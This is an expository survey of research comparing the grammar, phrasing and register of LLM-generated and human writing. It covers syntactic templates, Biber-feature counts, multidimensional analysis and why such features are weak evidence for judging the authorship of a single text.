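### Phrases with the same grammar but different words

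*Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text* (Shaib, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) defines a syntactic template as a recurring part-of-speech sequence. Phrases with almost no words in common can share a template. For example, "a romantic comedy about a corporate executive" and "a humorous insight into the perceived class" share only the word *a*, but both follow the sequence article, adjective, noun, preposition, article, adjective, noun.

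To find templates, the researchers labelled every word in a collection with its part of speech and took the 100 most common sequences of a given length, from four to eight labels. They did this separately for each model and for the human texts, so the method measures how much each source repeats its own patterns, not how often people use a fixed list of machine patterns.

They tested nine instruction-tuned models on summarising film reviews, news stories and medical evidence, three tasks for which human summaries were available. The table gives GPT-4o's results for six-word templates.

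| Task | Human texts with a template | GPT-4o texts with a template | Human templates per 1,000 words | GPT-4o templates per 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 46.4% | 98.2% | 40 | 41 |
| News | 36.0% | 91.0% | 13 | 26 |
| Medical evidence | 83.3% | 95.7% | 49 | 11 |

In the first two columns, GPT-4o looks much more repetitive than people, but a longer text has more chances to contain a template. Adjusted for length, the difference disappears for film reviews but remains for news, where GPT-4o used templates at twice the human rate. In medical summaries the human writers were more repetitive, because the genre has fixed ways of reporting results. In film reviews and news, all nine models used more templates per word than people did, but only two did so in medical summaries.

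Changing how a model samples its words made little difference to its use of templates. OLMo, an open model with 7 billion parameters, produced at least one template in about 97% of its film-review summaries at every temperature tested. Larger models weren't consistently less repetitive either. In the film summaries, the smallest version of Llama 2 produced 47 templates per 1,000 words and the largest produced 123.

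Because the developers of OLMo published its training data, Shaib and colleagues could search it for the model's templates. They took the 50,000 most common six-label sequences in a sample of the base model's training data and found about 75% of OLMo's templates among them, compared with about 34% of randomly chosen sequences that weren't templates. At the first saved stage of training, the model could already predict text that matched the templates more easily than other text. They conclude that models learn templates early, not during later training on instructions and preferences.

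This contrasts with overused words such as *nuanced*, which become common mainly after the base stage. But the evidence doesn't rule out a similar effect on templates. A sequence counts as a template if it is frequent in OLMo's output, so it is probably also frequent in English generally and in the training data. Instruction tuning could still make it much more common than it was in the base model's output. Testing this would require comparing templates in texts by the base and tuned versions.

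Changing how text is generated can reduce repetition. *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories* (2025) compares TinyStories, an earlier collection of machine-written children's stories, with a newer one whose prompts were designed for variety. *Once upon a time* occurred in 59% of the earlier stories, while the most common four-word phrase in the new ones, *took a deep breath*, occurred in 7.5%. Templates changed less. Every earlier story contained at least one of the 100 most frequent sequences of six grammatical labels, and 89% of the new stories still did, though the rate of these sequences fell from 26 to 16 per 1,000 words. Fixed phrases are therefore easier to remove than the grammatical patterns behind them, at least in these collections.

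More recent studies, using other measures, also find that models use a narrower range of grammar. Gude and colleagues analysed news text with a detailed computer grammar of English and found that people used a more diverse set of constructions than either the older or the newer models. Roongta and colleagues note that their test of repetition, which looks for identical openings, misses templates. Comparing grammar instead of exact words might therefore change their finding that some current models repeat themselves less than others.

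Shaib and colleagues do not claim that templates can identify machine text. To find a source's templates, a researcher needs a collection of its texts, which a teacher with one essay doesn't have. The presence of a template would also be a poor test, since more than a third of the human-written news summaries and nearly half of the human-written film summaries contained one.

### Judging one text by its phrases

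Overused phrases, like overused words, are usually too rare to establish who wrote a short text. If *crucial role* occurred at random at the rate found in the ChatGPT-3.5 essays, only about 30% of 500-word essays by that model would contain it.

The same problem affects *one of the most*, which Massaro found 2,787 times in eight million words of machine text and 870 times in the same amount of human text. If occurrences fell at random, about 16% of 500-word machine texts would contain the phrase, compared with 5% of human ones. Finding it would about triple the odds that a machine wrote the text, which is weak evidence on its own.

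Combining phrases improves detection, but only gradually. A detector that used ten independent phrases with these rates and flagged any text containing at least two of them would catch about 49% of the machine texts and wrongly flag nearly 10% of the human ones. Using hundreds of phrases would improve the results, but phrases are correlated, as other features are, and estimating the rate of each rare phrase takes a very large sample. Many phrases are also specific to a topic or to one model.

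A book contains many more phrases to count than an essay. Massaro found *as an AI* 110 times in about 31,000 words of the ChatGPT memoir, *I began to* more than 50 times and *despite these challenges* 16 times. The most frequent three-word sequence in the Henry Adams excerpt, *he could not*, occurred 22 times. An AI's memoir will mention AI, but the other two phrases have little to do with its subject. An editor would have reason to investigate repetition on this scale, but not a single *despite these challenges* in an essay.

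Published detectors based on collocations in the strict sense, with association scores as their features, are very hard to find. *Detecting LLM-generated text with Trigram–Cosine Stylometric Delta* (Salnikov and Bonch-Osmolovskaya, 2025) comes closer than most because its detector uses trigrams, or sequences of three items. But the detector measures the stylistic distance between texts, not how strongly pairs of words are associated, so its results don't show how well association scores would work.

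An average association score would at least not depend on particular phrases appearing in the text. A program could look up the MI of every pair of neighbouring words in an essay and take the mean, as researchers already do to assess learners' English. A 500-word essay has 499 such pairs, so every part of it would contribute to the score. The MI values would have to come from a large reference corpus, however, because most pairs occur only once in a short essay, which is too few times to estimate their strength.

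The score then depends on the choice of reference corpus. In the invented corpus at the start of this section, *crucial role* had an MI of 8.97. Suppose a million words of academic prose also contain the pair 50 times, but have 400 occurrences of *crucial* and 2,000 of *role*. The expected count is 0.8 and the MI is 5.97. The ratio of observed to expected occurrences is an eighth of what it was, although the pair is just as frequent and the essay hasn't changed.

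Pairs missing from the reference corpus have an observed count of zero, so their MI has no finite value, and the program must either leave them out or give them an arbitrary score. A corpus of 1990s English would probably have no examples of *vaccine hesitancy*, so the analysis of an essay on the subject could omit some of its most typical pairs. A newer corpus would include the phrase but might also contain machine text, which would make the collocations that LLMs favour look like ordinary English.

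Zhang and Crosthwaite calculated the scores within the essays, which avoids the need for an outside corpus but makes the scores depend even more on topic. *Fiscal austerity* has a high lambda of 9.1 in ChatGPT's essays mainly because one of the 30 titles was about fiscal austerity in South Korea. With different titles, the pair might not have occurred.

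## Grammatical features

Common grammatical constructions occur often enough for a program to compare their rates in fairly short texts, and they depend less on topic than words do. A 500-word essay may not contain *tapestry* or *crucial role*, but it always contains nouns, verbs and clauses. Most studies of grammar in LLM-generated text count the 67 "Biber features", which the linguist Douglas Biber used in 1988 to describe how English varies between registers.

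### How a program counts the Biber features

Reinhart and colleagues counted the features with a free program called pseudobibeR, which groups them into 16 categories, including tense, pronouns and negation. Some features are word lists, such as downtoners (*barely*, *nearly*, *slightly*), and two others are the type-token ratio and average word length.

Before pseudobibeR can count grammatical features, other software has to label each word with its part of speech and its grammatical relation to another word. In *the dog bit me*, for example, *dog* is a noun and the subject of *bit*. pseudobibeR then applies rules to these labels. The table gives simplified versions of some of these rules, which are in the source file *R/parse_functions.R*.

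| Feature | Example | What the program looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Present participial clause | *Stuffing his mouth with cookies*, Joe ran out the door | An *-ing* verb heading a subordinate clause, directly after punctuation or at the start of the text |
| *That* relative clause on subject position | the dog *that bit me* | *That* after a noun, number or determiner, as the subject of a verb |
| Nominalisation | *adjustment* | A noun ending in *-tion*, *-ment*, *-ness* or *-ity*, unless it is on a list of exceptions |
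| Phrasal coordination | *salt and pepper* | A conjunction directly between two nouns, verbs, adjectives or adverbs |
| Agentless passive | The task *was done* | A passive auxiliary without *by* two or three words later |

The program counts a relative clause (a clause that describes a noun) under the *that* feature only if *that* is the subject of the clause's verb, as in *the dog that bit me*. If *that* is the object, as in *the dog that I saw*, the program counts the clause under a different feature. Papers often label the *that* feature loosely. Reinhart and colleagues, for example, call it "'that' clauses as subject", which would normally mean that the whole clause is the subject of a sentence, as in *That the dog bit me surprised everyone*.

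The rules are approximations. The nominalisation rule misses *growth*, *removal* and *analysis* because they have other endings. The participial clause rule counts *She left, slamming the door* but not *She left slamming the door*, so a writer who uses more commas can appear to use more participles.

### Where the counts go wrong

The labels can also be wrong. The British National Corpus (BNC) user guide shows that *rising* can be a verb (*prices are rising*), an adjective (*the rising sun*) or a noun (*the attempted rising*). The word *that* is just as hard to label. It begins a relative clause in *the claim that surprised us*, but introduces what someone claimed in *the claim that we lost*. *Refining Syntactic Distinctions Using Decision Trees* (2025) describes retraining a tagger, a program that labels parts of speech, to separate these two uses.

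Le Foll and Shakir, in *The Multi-Feature Tagger of English (MFTE)*, report a manual check of 61,154 tags that their program assigned in 60 British and American texts. Overall precision was 97.1%, but 12 of the 74 features fell below 90% on precision or recall. They also note that some users of Biber's original tagger still have to correct features involving *that* and participial clauses. These features include the ones that LLMs overuse most in the studies below. pseudobibeR is a different program, so its error rates may differ.

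Errors distort a comparison only if they affect human and machine text unequally. If a program misses a fifth of the participial clauses in both, the ratio doesn't change. But according to the package's page on CRAN, a repository of statistical software, irregular spelling and punctuation make the counts unreliable, and human blogs and transcripts probably have more of both than LLM output. Suppose the program found 90% of the participial clauses in machine text and only 70% of those in human text. A measured ratio of 5.3 would then correspond to a true ratio of 4.1. Errors of that size would matter for small differences but couldn't explain the largest ones.

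### Participles and nominalisations in GPT-4o and Llama 3

Reinhart and colleagues started with 12,000 human texts in six genres, from academic writing to television scripts, and had six models continue each text's opening passage for about 500 words. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, and base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Models sometimes refused or gave unusably short answers, so the researchers kept only texts that all six had continued. This left 8,290 sets of passages, 31% fewer than at the start. If the models refused mainly violent or sexual passages, the remaining texts are tamer than the original sample.

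The table shows four features that GPT-4o overused.

| Feature | GPT-4o's rate ÷ human rate | Cohen's *d* |
|---|---|---|
| Present participial clauses | 5.3 | 1.38 |
| *That* relative clauses on subject position | 2.6 | 0.77 |
| Nominalisations | 2.1 | 1.23 |
| Phrasal coordination | 1.9 | 0.81 |

Cohen's *d* measures a difference in standard deviations, so it accounts for how much passages vary, which a ratio doesn't. The *that* clauses have a higher ratio than nominalisations but a lower *d*, probably because a 500-word passage contains only a few of them and the count varies a lot by chance. Nominalisations are therefore likely to be better evidence about a single passage.

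All four instruction-tuned models used participial clauses at two to five times the human rate. GPT-4o, for example, put two in one sentence: "Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring, evading Show's heavy blows." The models also used nominalisations at 1.5 to 2 times the human rate. Both constructions let a writer pack more into one sentence. A nominalisation such as *the rapid development of the software* turns a full statement (*they developed the software rapidly*) into a phrase that can be part of another sentence. Reinhart and colleagues describe the result as a dense, noun-heavy style that the models use even when continuing informal speech.

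GPT-4o used agentless passives at only about half the human rate, so its style isn't simply that of academic prose, where passives are common. Both GPT-4o models used more downtoners than people did and joined fewer clauses with conjunctions such as *and*, while all the Llama models did the opposite.

LLMs also make grammar less personal when they edit existing text. Jaques reports that essays written with LLMs had half as many pronouns as essays people wrote themselves, 14% more nouns and 33% more adjectives. Even when told to make minimal edits to human drafts, LLMs cut pronouns by 31–56% and increased adjectives by 40–87%. People revising drafts typically changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than 5%.

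Some of the features associated with human text may be signs of an inexperienced writer. *Students' Statistics Writing Before and After the Emergence of Large Language Models* (2026) compares student reports from before LLMs with LLM-generated reports and expert writing. First-person pronouns, contractions and discourse particles such as *well* and *anyway* were typical of the students, but earlier research had found these features more common in novice than in expert writing. A detector that treated them as signs of a human author would therefore work less well on expert writing.

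### Classifying texts by their grammar

The seven-way classifier described earlier is a random forest that Reinhart and colleagues trained on the Biber features. A random forest combines the predictions of many decision trees, each trained on a different random sample of the data. The classifier labelled 9.8% of human passages as machine-generated but only 4.2% of machine passages as human. In a collection that was half human, about one in eleven of the passages it labelled machine-generated would be human. Six in seven of the training passages came from models, which may have biased the classifier towards machine labels in unclear cases. That could explain why it misclassified human passages more often than machine ones.

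Separating human text from the output of one known model was easier. Random forests typically reached 93–98% accuracy, even when trained on one corpus and tested on another. The second corpus came from the Corpus of Contemporary American English and used the same models and continuation method, so the cross-corpus test mainly checks whether the results hold for other human texts.

Accuracy dropped sharply on a harder test, which used research abstracts that GPT-3.5 had written from the titles of preprints. Random forests trained on text from the instruction-tuned models still did better than chance, but those trained on text from the base models were right only 50% of the time. The genre, the model and the prompting method all changed at once, so the result doesn't show which change caused the drop.

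### Does instruction tuning cause the dense style?

The main evidence that instruction tuning causes the dense style is that the Llama 3 base models used most grammatical features at close to human rates, while the instruction-tuned versions did not. If the original training text caused the style, the base models should show it too. Model size doesn't explain it either, since the 70-billion-parameter Llama was no closer to human grammar than the 8-billion one, and GPT-4o was no closer than GPT-4o Mini.

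Classifiers can distinguish base models' text from human text even though the average feature rates are similar. A classifier that added up weighted feature counts did about as well as the random forests on the instruction-tuned models, but was right only about 75% of the time on the base models. The random forests did better on the base models because they could use combinations of features. For example, a base model might use two constructions at human rates overall but put them together in texts where people wouldn't.

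The two kinds of model received different prompts, which also weakens the comparison. The base models received only the opening passage, while the instruction-tuned models were also asked to continue it in the same style, tone and diction. Asking a model to match the style should, if anything, make its output more human, so the prompt seems unlikely to have caused the dense style. Still, also testing the tuned models with only the passage would have been a useful check.

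For closed models the argument is indirect. OpenAI hasn't released an untuned GPT-4o, so outside researchers can't measure how its grammar changed during tuning. But its grammar resembles that of the instruction-tuned Llama models, so instruction tuning is a plausible cause here too. Reinhart and colleagues point out that companies don't document their tuning in enough detail to show which part matters. It could be the preferences of the people who rate answers, or the kinds of task in the training examples, such as summarising.

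### A larger comparison across eight genres

*Interpretable Stylistic Variation in Human and LLM Writing* (Rallapalli, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these findings depend on the continuation method. It applied the same feature counter to 467,985 texts from RAID, a public collection for testing detectors. RAID has 13,371 human texts in eight genres, including recipes, poetry, news and Reddit posts. For each human text, 11 models wrote texts from its title alone, with several settings for choosing the next word. The models included GPT-2, GPT-3, ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Llama 2, all much older than current ones.

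*That* relative clauses on subject position were the most overused feature, and every model overused them. Nominalisations were also among the top five. Chat models, which were tuned for dialogue, overused dense constructions more than the others did. Reinhart and colleagues found similar results with newer models and long human-written openings as prompts, so the dense style isn't limited to one way of prompting. Other features varied by model. For example, all 11 models used fewer downtoners than people, whereas GPT-4o, which wasn't among them, used more.

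When Rallapalli and colleagues grouped the sources by similarity within each genre, human text often clustered with the base models, which supports the argument about instruction tuning. But Cohere's base and chat models stayed close together, so tuning doesn't always produce a large shift. Here too, the prompts differed, with chat models receiving a request such as "Write the abstract" and the others receiving the beginning of a document to continue.

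Genre influenced grammar more than the author did. The researchers averaged each feature for every combination of genre and source, which gave 96 profiles (8 genres × 12 sources). They then used principal component analysis to find the directions in which the profiles varied most. On the two main directions, a machine-written recipe was closer to a human recipe than to a poem by the same model. This is partly because the study included genres as different as poems and recipes, and there may still be a detectable difference between people and models in other directions. But the result shows why a detector shouldn't compare an essay's grammar with an average over all kinds of writing.

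Rallapalli and colleagues' own random forest reached an AUROC of about 0.98, but its F1 score for human texts was only 0.67. Just one text in 35 was human, so mislabelling even a small share of the machine texts as human produces many errors relative to the number of human texts. When the researchers trained the forest on all the data instead of reducing the number of machine texts, the F1 score fell to 0.21, although the AUROC hardly changed. This forest ranked the texts about as well as the first, but it labelled almost all of them as machine-generated.

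The most useful feature for this classifier was the type-token ratio, even though its average was nearly the same for people and models. Human values clustered around the average, while the models' values were more spread out, so an unusually high or low ratio suggested machine-generated text. Kendro and colleagues had found the opposite with ChatGPT's essays, which varied less than human ones. The results probably differ because RAID contains text from 11 models, including old ones that often repeat themselves and chat models with a more varied vocabulary. The accuracy of a test based on spread therefore depends on which models it has to detect.

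Text length may also have contributed. pseudobibeR normally calculates the moving-average ratio (MATTR), which adjusts for length, but it switches to the plain ratio for the whole batch if any document has fewer than 200 tokens. RAID includes poems and abstracts, and the models had no length limit, so this could easily have happened. The classifier would then have been using differences in length as well as vocabulary.

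### News text in which people used more participles

In *Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory*, Zamaraeva and colleagues (2025) found that people used participial clauses more than models did, with 1,736 in 25,000 human sentences and an average of 1,116 in the same number of machine sentences. They note that this does not confirm Sardinha's earlier finding of more participial modifiers in LLM text.

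It also seems to contradict Reinhart and colleagues, but the two studies are compatible because they examined different kinds of model. Reinhart and colleagues found the large excess of participles in instruction-tuned models and not in base ones. Zamaraeva and colleagues used base models from 2023 (four sizes of LLaMA, plus Falcon and Mistral) and had them complete the opening paragraphs of New York Times articles, given the headline and first three words. This difference doesn't explain why the base models used fewer participial clauses than the journalists, rather than about the same number. New York Times journalists may use more of them than most people.

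The studies also counted different things. Zamaraeva and colleagues used the English Resource Grammar, a detailed set of computer-readable rules that gives each sentence a complete grammatical structure. Their example of a participial clause is *having tried that*, which pseudobibeR would normally miss because *having* is only an auxiliary and *tried* doesn't directly follow punctuation.

Sentence length is unlikely to explain the difference in participial clauses. The human sentences were longer and had more room for participles, so counting per sentence instead of per 1,000 words could also affect the result. But the human sample had fewer ordinary clauses with a subject and predicate (17,850, compared with 27,753), and for every 100 of these it had about ten participial clauses, compared with four in the machine samples.

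Other results agree better with the Biber studies. The models used more relative clauses than the journalists (6,721 against 4,929). They also relied more on the most general constructions, while the journalists used more unusual ones, such as two descriptions in a row after a noun. However, with only nine datasets to compare, none of the differences in individual frequent constructions remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

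Zamaraeva and colleagues also compared 12 journalists with one another. Two journalists generally differed more in their grammar than a journalist and a model did. The researchers suggest that a model writes like an average of many authors. A text's distance from typical human grammar is therefore a poor guide to whether a person or a model wrote it, since a journalist with an unusual style could be farther from the average than a base model.

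### Rare word combinations and stacked nouns in newer models

Newer models have replaced all the models in these studies. In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) tested nine recent models from the Claude 5 and GPT-5.6 families, GLM and Kimi, along with five small open models. They collected 120 casual conversations, 45 coding sessions and 980 persuasive essays in September and October 2026. They measured features that psychologists associate with slow or difficult reading, rather than the Biber features.

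| Feature | Example |
|---|---|
| Three or more nouns in a row | *horror movie soundtrack generator* |
| An inanimate subject with a verb that normally needs a living one | *The whole conversation is eating its own tail* |
| A verb made from a noun | *calendar it* |
| An object relative clause without *that* | *the job you hate* |
| A long distance between related words | *The guitar* sitting in the corner *teaches* you nothing |

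They also counted rare n-grams, which are short word sequences that rarely occur in a reference corpus. One measure was the rate of adjacent word pairs absent from that corpus.

All nine recent models used rare word combinations and inanimate subjects of this kind more often than people did. Most also stacked more nouns, and in conversation most left out *that* more often. A model can overuse some stock phrases and still use rare combinations more often overall, because a phrase common in its output may be very rare in human English.

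The human baselines in this comparison are weak. For rare combinations and inanimate subjects, only the essays had one, written by American school students in grades 6 to 12. Clark and colleagues used only essays with one of the two highest scores, but adults would probably still use more unusual word combinations than these students. Where conversation had a baseline, it was film and television subtitles, which are a poor match for a chatbot's advice about renting a home.

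To avoid relying on human baselines, Clark and colleagues also translated each machine-generated sentence into Japanese and back, which keeps roughly the same meaning but changes the wording. If a feature became rarer, the model had probably chosen it over a more ordinary wording. Rare word pairs became less frequent for almost all the recent models. Translation tends to make any text more ordinary, so human writing would probably lose some of them too. But the text of the small Llama models and the Olmo base model changed much less, which suggests that the recent models' wording really was more unusual.

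The results for stacked nouns differ from those for older models. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* found more noun compounds in researchers' original passages than in GPT-3.5's edited versions, and Zamaraeva and colleagues saw signs that journalists used more of them than base models did. This pattern may have reversed in newer models, but Clark and colleagues counted only sequences of three or more nouns, and the other studies looked at different genres. In the essays, translation significantly changed the number of stacked nouns for only two models.

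Training after the base stage also seems to matter. In the three versions of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, the changes under translation were smallest in the base model, larger in the instruction-tuned version and largest in the version trained to reason, which was similar to the recent commercial models on these measures. However, the dense style doesn't necessarily increase with each release. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than Opus 5 in 19 of 21 comparisons, although the difference was clear in only eight.

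Clark and colleagues suspect that training on mathematics and code rewards correct answers however hard they are to read, and that limits on length then favour compressed wording. They tested part of this idea on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model. The model had to turn descriptions of events into sentences, and could often choose between a shorter and a longer wording, such as *knew the answer was wrong* and *knew that the answer was wrong*. A correct sentence in the right format earned one point, minus a penalty λ for each token.

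Some training runs also penalised the model for moving away from its original behaviour, with a strength β. In theory, if the shorter wording saves Δ tokens, training should end with

log(new odds of short wording) = log(old odds) + λΔ/β.

Suppose the model originally chose each wording half the time and the shorter one saves one token. With β = 0.04, a penalty of 0.01 per token should raise the share of short wordings to 56%, and a penalty of 0.1 to 92%. With β = 0, only the length of training limits the shift. In those runs, the model left out *that* more than 98% of the time at every penalty above zero, whereas people choose between the two wordings according to context.

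A model rewarded for short sentences learned to write them. It also left out *that* in places it hadn't practised, such as *so that* and *sure that*. Of four unrelated constructions, only one changed (*the old house's roof* instead of *the roof of the old house*), and only when β was zero.

The experiment therefore shows that a length penalty can change a model's grammar, but not that such a penalty caused the style of the commercial models. Human raters have tended to reward longer answers, so Clark and colleagues think any pressure to compress is more likely to come from training on problems with checkable answers. The results for Olmo's reasoning version are consistent with this, but its training differed from the instruction-tuned version's in more than one way.

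## Dimensions of register variation

Grammatical features usually vary together. A text with many nouns, for example, tends to have many prepositions and long words, and few contractions or questions. Biber's multidimensional analysis identifies these groups of features and turns each into a scale for scoring texts. Applied to machine text, it can show whether dozens of separate differences from human writing reflect one or two broader ones, such as a style too formal for the situation.

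### From counts to dimension scores

Berber Sardinha (2025), in *Corpus Linguistics and Artificial Intelligence*, describes the procedure, which has six main steps.

1. Researchers collect complete texts from known registers. They need at least five texts for every feature they plan to count, so 67 features require at least 335 texts.
2. A program tags the texts and counts the features.
3. It converts the counts to rates per 1,000 words.
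4. It standardises each rate against a reference corpus, by subtracting the corpus average and dividing by the standard deviation. If contractions average 20 per 1,000 words with a standard deviation of 20, a text with 4 per 1,000 gets (4 − 20)/20 = −0.8. Without this step, very common features such as nouns would swamp the rare ones.
5. Factor analysis takes the correlations between all pairs of features and looks for a few underlying factors that could explain them. Each feature gets a loading on each factor, which shows how closely it follows that factor. If two features have strong loadings with opposite signs, texts with a lot of one usually have little of the other.
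6. The researchers read texts from both ends of each factor and name it after the function that its features share. It is then called a dimension.

To score a text on a dimension, the program adds the standardised rates of features with positive loadings and subtracts the rates of features with negative loadings. Biber identified six dimensions in his 1988 study of 23 spoken and written registers.

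| Dimension | High scores | Low scores | Features that raise the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Involved | Informational | Contractions, questions, private verbs such as *think* |
| 2 | Narrative | Non-narrative | Past tense, third-person pronouns |
| 3 | Explicit reference | Situation-dependent reference | *Which* and *who* relative clauses, nominalisations |
| 4 | Overt persuasion | Neutral exposition | Infinitives, *will*, *should* |
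| 5 | Abstract | Non-abstract | Passives, linking words such as *however* |
| 6 | Elaborated in real time | Integrated | *That* clauses after verbs, demonstratives |

Situation-dependent reference uses words like *here* and *yesterday*, which make sense only to someone who knows where and when the text is set. It is arbitrary which end of a dimension gets high scores, and some studies reverse the third dimension.

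Suppose a text has standardised rates of −0.8 for contractions, −0.5 for private verbs, +1.2 for nouns and +0.9 for prepositions. On the first dimension, contractions and private verbs have positive loadings, while nouns and prepositions have negative ones, so the score is (−0.8 − 0.5) − (1.2 + 0.9) = −3.4, towards the informational end. None of the four rates is unusual by itself, but each one lowers the score. The full dimension has more than 20 features.

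### Biber's dimensions or new ones

A researcher can score machine texts on Biber's dimensions or run a new factor analysis on a collection that includes them. Biber's dimensions make it easier to compare studies, and linguists have decades of experience interpreting them. But they describe how human registers differ, so they can miss a combination of features that no human register has. If a model used unusually many nouns and unusually many contractions, the two would cancel out on the first dimension and the text would look average.

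A new analysis could detect that combination, but its dimensions depend on the texts that go into it. If all the machine texts come from one model and two genres, a new dimension may describe only that model in those genres, and its scores won't be comparable with those from other studies.

Dentella, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human*, derived new dimensions from 20 features of 200 texts. People wrote half of the texts and ChatGPT-3.5 wrote the other half, and each half contained 50 student essays and 50 encyclopedia entries. The first dimension, information density, separated the human essays from the other three groups. ChatGPT's essays were about as dense as Wikipedia entries.

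The second dimension separated human from machine texts in both genres. ChatGPT's texts had more nominalisations and phrasal coordination, while the human texts had more adverbs and passives. Dentella and colleagues consider this pattern nearly unique to machine text, but it largely resembles Biber's third dimension, where nominalisations and phrasal coordination belong to the explicit end and adverbs to the situation-dependent end. Only the passives don't fit, so Biber's dimensions would probably have picked up much of this difference too.

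### ChatGPT on Biber's dimensions

Berber Sardinha (2024), in *AI-generated vs human-authored texts*, scored conversations, news, academic writing and student essays on Biber's first five dimensions. The machine texts, which came from a GPT model available before 2024, were more informational, less narrative and less persuasive than the human texts, and they referred less to the immediate situation. They were also more abstract than the human texts in conversation but less abstract in academic writing.

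Berber Sardinha then used linear discriminant analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the scores that best separates two groups. It classified 79% of the machine texts and 69% of the human texts correctly. He concludes that machine texts can be identified "with relative ease", but its false positive rate of 31% is far too high for judging anyone's work. If people had written half the texts in a collection, they would also have written 28% of those it flagged as machine-generated.

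The random forests that Reinhart and colleagues trained on all of Biber's features did much better. Their texts and models were different, but the gap suggests that reducing 67 features to five scores discards information a classifier could use. Berber Sardinha's prompts may also have exaggerated the differences in style. Nieth and colleagues point out that there was one generic prompt per register, which gives a model little information about who is speaking or why.

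*AI or student writing?* (Goulart, Matte and colleagues, 2024) compared assignments by L2 undergraduate writers with ChatGPT's versions. ChatGPT's texts were more informational, more explicit, less narrative, less persuasive and less abstract. A noun-heavy style like ChatGPT's can still score low on Biber's abstract dimension, which depends mainly on passives and linking words. GPT-4o, for one, uses few passives. The persuasion score reflects infinitives, certain modal verbs and verbs such as *urge*, not how convincing the text is.

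Goulart and colleagues also recorded each text's purpose, audience and layout. ChatGPT used more headings and fewer references than students. Students often combined several purposes in one essay, such as telling a story to support an argument, while ChatGPT mostly argued or explained. Its personal narratives were the closest to the students' work, so a teacher who compared only those would overestimate how well ChatGPT imitates students.

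### Letters that read like essays

In a study described in Berber Sardinha's 2025 article, he and Shimazumi derived the dimensions only from human texts, 500 model answers from English-language textbooks published between 1996 and 2021. The answers covered 16 registers, from formal letters to reviews. The researchers gave ChatGPT-3.5 each model answer and had it write an exercise that would lead to that answer. Several hours later, they had it answer the exercise without the original text.

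The first dimension has stance adverbs, contractions and first-person pronouns at one end, and nominalisations, long words and prepositions at the other. It closely resembles Biber's first dimension. ChatGPT's texts were more impersonal than the textbook writers' in nearly every register, including those that call for a personal tone. In one informal letter, ChatGPT described zoos as "a nuanced amalgamation of pros and cons".

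Berber Sardinha calls this register metamorphosis, because the text has the outward form of one register and the grammar of another. He attributes it to a "register deficit", meaning that models learn from text without labels for audience or purpose and so can't connect grammar with situation. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the results for base models, which learn from the same kind of unlabelled text but stay close to human grammar when they continue a passage. Base models evidently learn a good deal about registers. Instruction-tuned models may have learned it too, but may not use it when they answer a request.

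The textbook answers averaged only 214 words, so scores for single texts are unreliable. The averages for letters and essays, which are based on about 60 to 90 texts each, are much more reliable than those for brochures, which are based on three.

The size of the mismatch also depends on the register, since a dense style is much less noticeable where people write densely too. *Register alignment of ChatGPT-generated academic texts* (2026) compares 100 human and 100 ChatGPT texts from journal articles and textbooks in biology and history. ChatGPT's journal articles were fairly close to the human ones, but its biology textbook passages often had the dense, technical style of a journal article instead of the simpler style that students need.

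### Dimensions made of words

Lexical multidimensional analysis uses the same statistics but counts lemmas instead of grammatical features. Factor analysis groups words that tend to appear in the same texts, and researchers interpret each group as a discourse, meaning a way of talking about the world. A grammatical dimension might show that a song is narrative, while a lexical one might show that it presents life as a struggle.

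Berber Sardinha and Delfino applied this method to 2,000 song lyrics by humans and 2,000 by ChatGPT-4, Gemini and two versions of Llama 2, spread evenly over country, pop, rap, rock and soul. Words such as *voiceless*, *warrior*, *storyteller* and *empower* are at one end of the first dimension, and words such as *sweetheart*, *telephone*, *hotel* and *loneliness* are at the other. Gemini's rap lyrics averaged 85.3 on this dimension and ChatGPT's 25.8, while human rap averaged about 4.

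The human score is about 81 points below Gemini's, which is a very large gap. Berber Sardinha describes it as about 20 times lower, but ratios mean little on this scale because zero is only the average of the collection. In his reading, the models turn rap about discrimination into general stories of personal courage. One Gemini lyric includes the phrase "the tapestry of life's travails", so the overused vocabulary of machine prose also appears in machine-written rap.

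The researchers' word selection probably widened this gap. They ran a keyword search for every combination of source and genre, such as Gemini rap, and put the resulting words into the factor analysis. This guaranteed that words typical of Gemini's rap were included, so a dimension separating Gemini's rap from other lyrics was likely to emerge. The dimension describes these songs well, but as a test for machine authorship it would have the same weaknesses as a word list, because it depends on topic and on the models that supplied the words.

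### Continuations in English and Czech

For *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, researchers at Charles University in Prague scored 16 models on the dimensions, most of them at several settings. The English texts came from AI-Brown, in which each model continued 500 samples of published British English. The human continuations used for comparison were about 1,500 words long. The Czech texts came from AI-Koditex, which has 676 samples, and the researchers scored them on eight dimensions that Cvrček and colleagues had earlier derived from 137 features of Czech.

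Human texts also change as they go on. In the English samples, the later part was on average 1.5 points more informational on the first dimension than the opening. The benchmark therefore measures a model's shift relative to the variation within human texts. For each dimension *d*, the score is

b_d = average of (human continuation − machine continuation) ÷ standard error of (human continuation − human opening).

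The overall score, B, is the length of the vector of these values. For English, B = √(b₁² + b₂² + … + b₆²). A model that always matched the human continuation would score 0.

These scores can make a difference look larger than it is, because the standard error shrinks as the number of texts grows. In an invented example, the differences between the openings and continuations of human texts have a standard deviation of 5 points. With 500 texts, the standard error is 5/√500, or about 0.22. If a model's continuations are on average 4 points too informational, dividing by the standard error gives a score of about 18. But 4 points is less than one standard deviation, so many single continuations would look ordinary. The benchmark is therefore a sensitive way to compare models but provides little evidence about whether a particular text came from one.

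Most models made the English texts more informational, more explicit and less abstract. The shift towards explicit reference was the most consistent, and in many models it was very large. This fits the results for single features, because GPT-4o uses nominalisations and phrasal coordination, both features of explicit reference, about twice as often as people do. The models' texts differed much less from human writing in narrative style and on the sixth dimension.

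The base version of Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters had the best overall result. Its shift was about as large as the difference between the two parts of the human texts. Davinci-002, an older base model from OpenAI, also did well, particularly on explicit reference, but its output differed significantly from the human texts on three other dimensions.

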